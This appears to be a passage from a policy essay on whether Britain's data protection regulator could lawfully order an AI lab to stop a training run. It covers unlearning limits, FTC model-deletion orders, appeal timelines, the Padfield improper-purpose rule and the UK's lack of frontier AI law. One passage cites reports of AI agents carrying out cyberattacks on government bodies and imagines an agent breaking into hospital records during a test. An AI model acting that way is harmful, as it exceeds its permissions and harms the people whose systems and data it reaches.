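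Checking the result is difficult too. One attack feeds the model artificial inputs that match no real words, and adjusts them until the missing text appears. *SoK* reports that the attack cannot reliably show whether unlearning has worked, because adjusting the inputs so freely is close to training the model again, so an inspector might find an address that was no longer in the weights. *PrivUn* (2026) describes similarly shallow forgetting when developers try to unlearn private information, along with ripple effects on other material.

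The lab could block the address with an output filter instead. This would protect the man from people who use the chatbot through the lab's own service, which may be what he cares about most. But the information would remain in the weights, and anyone who had downloaded them could use the model without the filter. If the ICO insisted on removal, the only reliable method would be to retrain the model without the data.

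The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first ordered a company to delete models in its 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook users' data. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the company had to delete "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" that data. In its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company, the FTC introduced the term "affected work product" for models and algorithms developed even partly from the disputed data.

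The FTC then applied the remedy to cases in which models were not the main concern. In 2022 the company behind Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete the personal information it had improperly collected from children, along with any models built on it. Davis Wright Tremaine suggested in *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) that deletion might become a standard term in FTC settlements. By July 2023 the FTC had used the remedy in five cases. CyberScoop wrote that a company that trained a large language model on improperly obtained data could face the same order.

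The American wording is easier for a regulator to use than the British law because it covers a model based on how it was made, so the FTC need not prove that any personal data remains in the weights. The ICO could argue that deletion is an appropriate remedy for unlawful training, but section 149 has no wording like the FTC's, and a tribunal would ask why a filter or a smaller correction was not enough.

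These examples also differ in scale, since none of the three companies depended on a model that had taken months to train on thousands of chips. Under the "in whole or in part" test, a lab that unlawfully used a few thousand chats could have to delete a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as well as any later models trained on its answers. A British tribunal would probably find that hard to accept unless the lab had broken the law deliberately. If the lab had already published the weights, deleting its own copy would achieve very little.

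### The length of a run and the length of an appeal

A British appeal can take years, longer than a frontier training run, which takes months. Epoch AI has studied training times for 38 models released since 2020. One of its researchers wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* that recent large runs often take up to 90 days. Training times had grown by about 30% a year over the previous decade. If that growth continued, runs would take about nine months by the end of this decade, though the researcher called this a naive extrapolation.

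Experian waited 28 months for its first ruling. In that time, a developer could complete nine consecutive 90-day training runs, or three of the nine-month runs that might come later. Clearview's case has already lasted longer than 28 months.

The investigation could also outlast the run, and the model might already be on sale by the time the ICO knew enough to act. The ICO took more than five months to draft its order against Snap, whose product was already public, whereas labs seldom announce the start of a training run.

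An urgent notice would shift the pressure to the lab, which would have to stop training while it contested the notice. If the lab rents 16,000 chips at an assumed price of $2 an hour each, leaving them idle costs about $770,000 a day. A frontier lab in late 2026 would be using many more chips. The lab's application to the High Court to remove the notice's urgency could affect the run more than its appeal.

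The chips need not stay idle, however. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) draws on figures that became available when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public. Besides final training runs, companies use their research chips to run experiments, make synthetic data and train models they never release. A lab under the narrow ban could bring some of that work forward while it removed the British accounts. The wide ban would leave fewer options, because experiments on scraped text also count as processing, but the lab could still work on code and mathematics.

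If an ordinary notice survived its appeal, the ban would apply to whatever the lab was training next, not to the run that prompted the notice. By then the lab would probably have replaced the model from that run at least once, and it would have had more than two years to build a filter or find other data.

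## Whether a privacy order may be used to slow AI for safety reasons

Government testers might conclude that a model in training at a London lab will be able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. No British law lets a regulator halt the training for that reason. But if the lab has also scraped a patients' forum without meeting the conditions for special category data, the ICO might be able to halt the training for that breach. A minister could ask the ICO to do so, or its own board could think of it.

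English law restricts the use of a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. Whether the ICO could lawfully order a developer to stop processing personal data in order to slow AI for safety reasons depends largely on whether it would have made the same order if the model had posed no safety risk.

### The milk case and the rule about purposes

Lawyers usually trace the rule to the House of Lords' decision in *Padfield and Others v. Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food and Others* (1968). A marketing board bought milk from farmers across England and Wales at prices that varied by region. Farmers in the south-east thought their price was too low, but the other regions could always outvote them on the board. The statute allowed the minister to send complaints to a committee of investigation. He refused to send theirs, partly because people would expect him to act if the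 committee agreed with them.

The judges ordered the minister to reconsider. The statute seemed to leave the choice entirely to him, but Lord Reid reasoned that Parliament must have given him the discretion "to promote the policy and objects of the Act", which did not include sparing him an awkward decision. Dobson, in *Threads of Steel*, describes the principle as a modern canon of public law that affects all public authorities. The farmers gained little, because the minister still declined to change the prices after the committee upheld their complaint.

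A later dispute over housing is closer to an AI moratorium. In 2010 the communities secretary had a power to revoke regional planning strategies and used it to scrap all of them at once. The housebuilder Cala Homes challenged this, and the High Court held that it was unlawful because he was dismantling a system that Parliament had created and had not repealed. Dobson recounts that Cala Homes lost a further challenge in May 2011. The Court of Appeal accepted that planners could take account of the government's intention to abolish the strategies through a new Act. By analogy with the High Court's ruling, the ICO could not turn a power to remedy particular failures into a general ban on training large models.

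Officials often have more than one reason for a decision, and the courts have not settled on a single test for when an improper reason makes the decision unlawful. In 1905 the House of Lords upheld Westminster council's decision to build public lavatories under a street because the lavatories were the main object, although the works also gave pedestrians a subway that the council had no power to build for its own sake. In the 1980s a High Court judge applied a stricter test to London's education authority. The authority could pay for advertising that informed people about its work, but it also wanted to turn them against government spending limits. The judge held that the campaign was unlawful because this second aim had materially influenced the decision.

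In a 1998 case about police access to an accountant's records, the House of Lords preferred to ask which purpose was dominant. Hong Kong's courts, which inherited English public law, use a similar test. CLIC, a Hong Kong legal information service, explains that a purpose isn't dominant if the authority would have used the power without it, and that the person challenging the decision has to prove the hidden aim. Hong Kong rulings do not bind British judges, but it is useful to ask whether the ICO would have issued a stop-processing order anyway.

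### A notice given with two motives

Under Article 51 of the UK GDPR, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 6 (Art. 51 – 59)*, the regulator's purpose is to protect people's fundamental rights and freedoms "in relation to processing" and to help personal data flow freely. In Snap's case, the ICO interpreted "rights and freedoms" to include the right to life. Someone who favoured a wide reading of the power could argue that a model capable of helping with a biological attack threatens that right.

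The words "in relation to processing" make this argument difficult, because the harm has only a weak link to anybody's personal data. The danger would come from what the model had learned about pathogens, and the victims of an attack would suffer whether or not their data was in the training set.

The ICO therefore needs a real data protection failure to act on, and the lawfulness of its order would depend on how it came to give it. Its files on the London lab might show any of these histories:

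- The ICO had already found the forum data and was drafting a notice when the test results arrived. Officials were relieved that the order would also slow a dangerous model. Like Westminster's subway, this is a side effect, and the order would very probably be lawful.
- The ICO knew that several labs had scraped the forum and had planned to write to all of them. After seeing the test results, it gave this lab alone an urgent ban. The breach is real, but the danger has affected both the choice of lab and the severity of the order. A judge who asked whether the safety aim had materially influenced the decision might well strike it down.
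- A minister wanted the run stopped, and the ICO's staff searched the lab's paperwork until they found an incomplete impact assessment. This is pretextual use, and the *Padfield* rule forbids it.

The duty to give reasons makes the ICO's position awkward in the case of the lab singled out for an urgent ban. If the notice mentions biological weapons, the lab will argue that the ICO considered an irrelevant factor. If the notice leaves them out, it omits a reason that affected the decision. The ICO's emails and minutes might reveal the omission during the litigation, and the timing alone would make a tribunal suspicious.

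The ICO's order must also be proportionate to the failure. Removing a patients' forum from the training data would remedy the failure without stopping the rest of the run. If the ICO banned the whole run, it would need to explain why the smaller measure was not enough, and its real reason would be concern about the weapon. An order much broader than the breach seems to require would be some of the best evidence a lab could have that the ICO was acting for another purpose.

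Motive matters slightly less here than it did in *Padfield*, because the tribunal can reconsider the facts, while the judges in *Padfield* could only send the decision back. If the tribunal thought the ICO had acted for the wrong reason, it could still substitute a narrower notice justified by the forum data alone. The lab might then have to delete the forum data even though it had won the argument about motive.

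### Whether ministers can instruct the regulator

Ministers cannot instruct the ICO to issue a stop-processing order. Article 52 of the UK GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires the regulator to act with complete independence, to "neither seek nor take instructions from anybody", and to remain free of indirect influence. This covers its enforcement powers, so an order the ICO issued because a minister told it to would be open to challenge even if the lab had broken the law.

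Ministers can still give the ICO information. If the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, found that a model reproduced strangers' medical records, it could send the ICO its evidence and let the ICO draw its own conclusions. A minister's private message saying that the government would welcome a ban would be harder to defend.

Ministers' only formal power over individual cases is to certify exemptions. Under the Data Protection Act, a cabinet minister can certify that national security requires processing to be exempt from parts of data protection law, including enforcement notices. Ministers could use this power to protect a defence project from the ICO, but not to make the ICO stop a commercial lab.

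The regulator's independence in practice also depends on who runs and pays for it. Ministers set the fees that fund most of its data protection work and appoint most of its board. When the Lords debated the change of structure in March 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones argued that these appointments increased the risk of political interference. Lord Leong replied for the government that sharing decisions across a board would make the regulator more independent. Their exchange is in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026).

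Both arguments have some merit. A minister would find it harder to influence seven outsiders in private than one commissioner, but would have less need to after choosing them. Clement-Jones also said the new structure gave ministers more influence over the regulator's strategic priorities. This seems overstated, because the 2025 Act leaves the ICO to write its own strategy. An earlier bill, which lapsed in 2024, would have let ministers issue a statement of priorities for the ICO.

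The ICO's new leadership has close connections to government, as is common for a British regulator. Markson reported that Scott McPherson, one of the seven non-executives, had been a director general in four government departments. As culture secretary, Nandy (2026) told Parliament in *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance* that the independent review of the regulator's culture would also examine its relationship with its sponsoring department. None of this is evidence that a minister has tried to influence a particular case.

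### Innovation, public security and growth

The 2025 Act gave the ICO a principal objective with two parts: securing an appropriate level of protection for personal data and promoting public trust in how organisations use it. According to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025), several other duties sit below that objective. The ICO must consider:

- the desirability of promoting innovation and competition
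- the importance of preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime
- the need to safeguard public security and national security
- the fact that children merit specific protection.

These duties took effect on 20 August 2025, when the first regulations listed in *Data Use and Access Act 2025 plans for commencement* came into force.

Of the statute's provisions, the public security duty best supports a safety motive. If two labs had made the same mistake, the ICO could perhaps investigate the one with the more dangerous model first and say so openly. The principal objective also requires the ICO to take account of "matters of general public interest", which could include preventing an attack.

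But the ICO weighs these matters when it uses its data protection powers, and they give it no new powers. It still has to find a failure and choose a remedy. The innovation duty also weighs against stopping a training run. Other legislation requires regulators to be proportionate and consistent, and to act only where action is needed, so the lab could ask why nine of its rivals were still training on similar data.

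Ministers have pressed regulators to support growth. In late 2024 they asked the main regulators for ideas, and the ICO replied in early 2025 with five initiatives. Slaughter and May describes their progress a year later. The ICO had published updated guidance on international transfers and was working on its code of practice for AI and automated decisions. It planned cheaper compliance support for small firms and wanted ministers to relax the consent rules for some low-risk online advertising. It also had funding to design a scheme that would let companies test new ideas while temporarily exempt from some data protection requirements. The exemptions would need a change in the law.

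In January 2026, ministers next asked the ICO for a plan to enable safe AI innovation. The ICO replied in May, promising the AI code, guidance on AI agents and help for consumers, with a new AI strategy to follow. The published summary does not mention halting or slowing training.

An order to stop a frontier training run would force the ICO to choose between protecting the public and supporting growth. William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that the two "do not need to be in tension" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Often they aren't, since people are more likely to use a chatbot they trust. In the Lords debate, the Conservative peer Viscount Camrose asked how the government would ensure that the regulator could balance the two, and Leong said he would have to reply later.

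### The objection that this would be a pretext

The main objection is that a privacy order addresses the wrong harm. It protects the people whose posts and records are in the training data. Most of the people at risk from a biological weapon are not in that group, and training a model on different web pages would not make them safer.

The order would also end once the lab complied, however dangerous the model was. The lab could remove the forum's data, document its reasons for using the remaining data and resume training, probably within weeks. The ICO would have no proper reason to refuse. If it kept finding new faults with the paperwork because it was worried about the weapon, each refusal would strengthen the lab's case on appeal.

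The ICO's power to stop processing would not affect a dangerous model trained without personal data, such as a biological model that learns from virus genomes or a hacking tool that improves by attacking practice computers with only invented accounts. A chatbot that writes harmless birthday poems, however, might have learned from millions of people's posts. The use of personal data is therefore often a poor guide to how dangerous an AI system is.

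Using a privacy order to slow AI for safety reasons would also make the ICO's ordinary work harder. The ICO relies on companies to disclose their plans before launch, and when it withheld its correspondence with Meta, it argued that publicity would make companies less candid. A developer would have the same reason to hold back if it thought an impact assessment might become an excuse to shut down its training. A future government could also use the same tactic for worse reasons, such as stopping a chatbot that criticised ministers.

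In autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, relied partly on copyright law, which has another purpose, when he said that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His reasons were that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

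John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but this usually leads to a lawsuit from the owner rather than a ban. In the closest British case, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the developer, Stability AI, had trained its model in Britain. Copyright owners can also sell a licence, which removes the copyright objection to the model. Data protection law includes a power to order a halt, but as a safety measure it has the same weakness as copyright law, because a developer can comply without making the model safer. Relying on either law may also give ministers an excuse not to write a better one.

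### The argument for using the law that exists

People who want strict enforcement usually argue that large-scale training breaks privacy law and that the regulator should do its job, rather than calling enforcement a way to slow AI. *The Great Scrape*, by the American legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, argues more broadly that scraping personal data violates nearly all the main principles that privacy laws share, including consent, purpose limits and the rule against collecting more than necessary.

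European campaigners make narrower claims. When noyb complained about Meta in 2024, it cited a 2023 EU ruling that legitimate interests did not justify Meta's use of people's data for personalised advertising without consent. It saw no reason why training an undefined "AI technology" should be easier to justify. Open Rights Group similarly demanded consent in Britain. If these groups are right, the ICO could lawfully order many developers to stop using much of their data even if their models were safe.

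The reply is that advertising and training use people's data differently. An advertiser studies a woman's posts to decide what to sell her, while a developer mostly uses them to teach a model how people write. The Cologne court found Meta's training lawful for broadly similar reasons, and both the ICO and the European Data Protection Board accept that legitimate interests can sometimes be a valid basis for training. A very strict reading of the law would also threaten search engines, which copy pages about people without asking them.

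In his evidence, Malcolm said he thought the principles of data protection law still worked for AI, but accepted that some were hard to apply. If a person's data cannot be deleted from a model, a regulator may have to consider whether filters and blocks protect that person well enough. Using less data can also make a model more biased, which complicates the rule against collecting more than necessary. These difficulties are good reasons for caution about banning all training on personal data, but much weaker reasons for tolerating a lab that scraped an HIV support forum without ever considering the people on it.

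Supporters of enforcement can reasonably add that an order is not a pretext merely because somebody welcomes its side effects. A council that closes a restaurant because of rats may also be pleased that the street will be quieter. Similarly, an official who worries about AI may properly issue an order over the patients' forum, provided that the privacy problem with the forum is the reason for both the order and its scope. Otherwise the most dangerous labs could escape any privacy order by pointing to the regulator's fear of their models.

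In some cases the privacy problem and the safety problem are the same. Breese mentions reports that AI agents built by American labs had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. If an agent broke into a British hospital's records during a test, and the ICO found that the developer had broken data protection law, the ICO could order the developer to keep the agent away from real systems until the developer had proper controls. The order would address the actual danger by restricting how the developer ran the agent, but it probably wouldn't restrict the training of the developer's next model.

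The practical argument for using a privacy order is that the ICO already has the power to issue one. Malcolm confirmed that the ICO has no veto over new AI products and that its remit is limited to personal data, but said it had the powers it needed to deal with harms involving such data. When Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, asked whether the focus on personal data was now too narrow, Malcolm called questions about regulating models more generally "legitimate" and said the government was considering them.

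### The AI law that Britain has not passed

Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim. By December 2026 the government had not passed such a law and was arguing against one.

In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, but the government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The same month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights described the existing law as "patchy and confused" and called for immediate action (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

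*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, is more directly relevant to stopping a training run. It found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps. These include a lack of powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and insufficient controls on training and on companies' internal use of models before release. The AI Security Institute cannot fill these gaps because it isn't a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

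The government has moved further on inspection. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This could give ministers better evidence that a model was dangerous, but unless the bill also let them act on that evidence, they would still be tempted to look for another law that did.

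The government wants an international agreement before any dedicated AI legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to establish common standards. Four days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

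Reynolds's concern also applies to privacy orders. An American lab that might withhold its models because of a new AI law might also withhold them because the ICO had halted its training. Ministers who share this concern would probably rather the ICO left a lab alone than invented a reason to stop it.

The rule from the milk case applies there too, because that minister's mistake was refusing to use a power. If the ICO had strong evidence of unlawful training and declined to act only because ministers feared losing access to American models, a campaign group could ask the High Court to make it reconsider. The case would be hard to win, because the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2023 that the regulator has wide discretion over how far to pursue a complaint, and the ICO could say that it had weighed innovation as Parliament required. The ICO's position would be weaker if its files showed that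 it had followed a minister's instructions.
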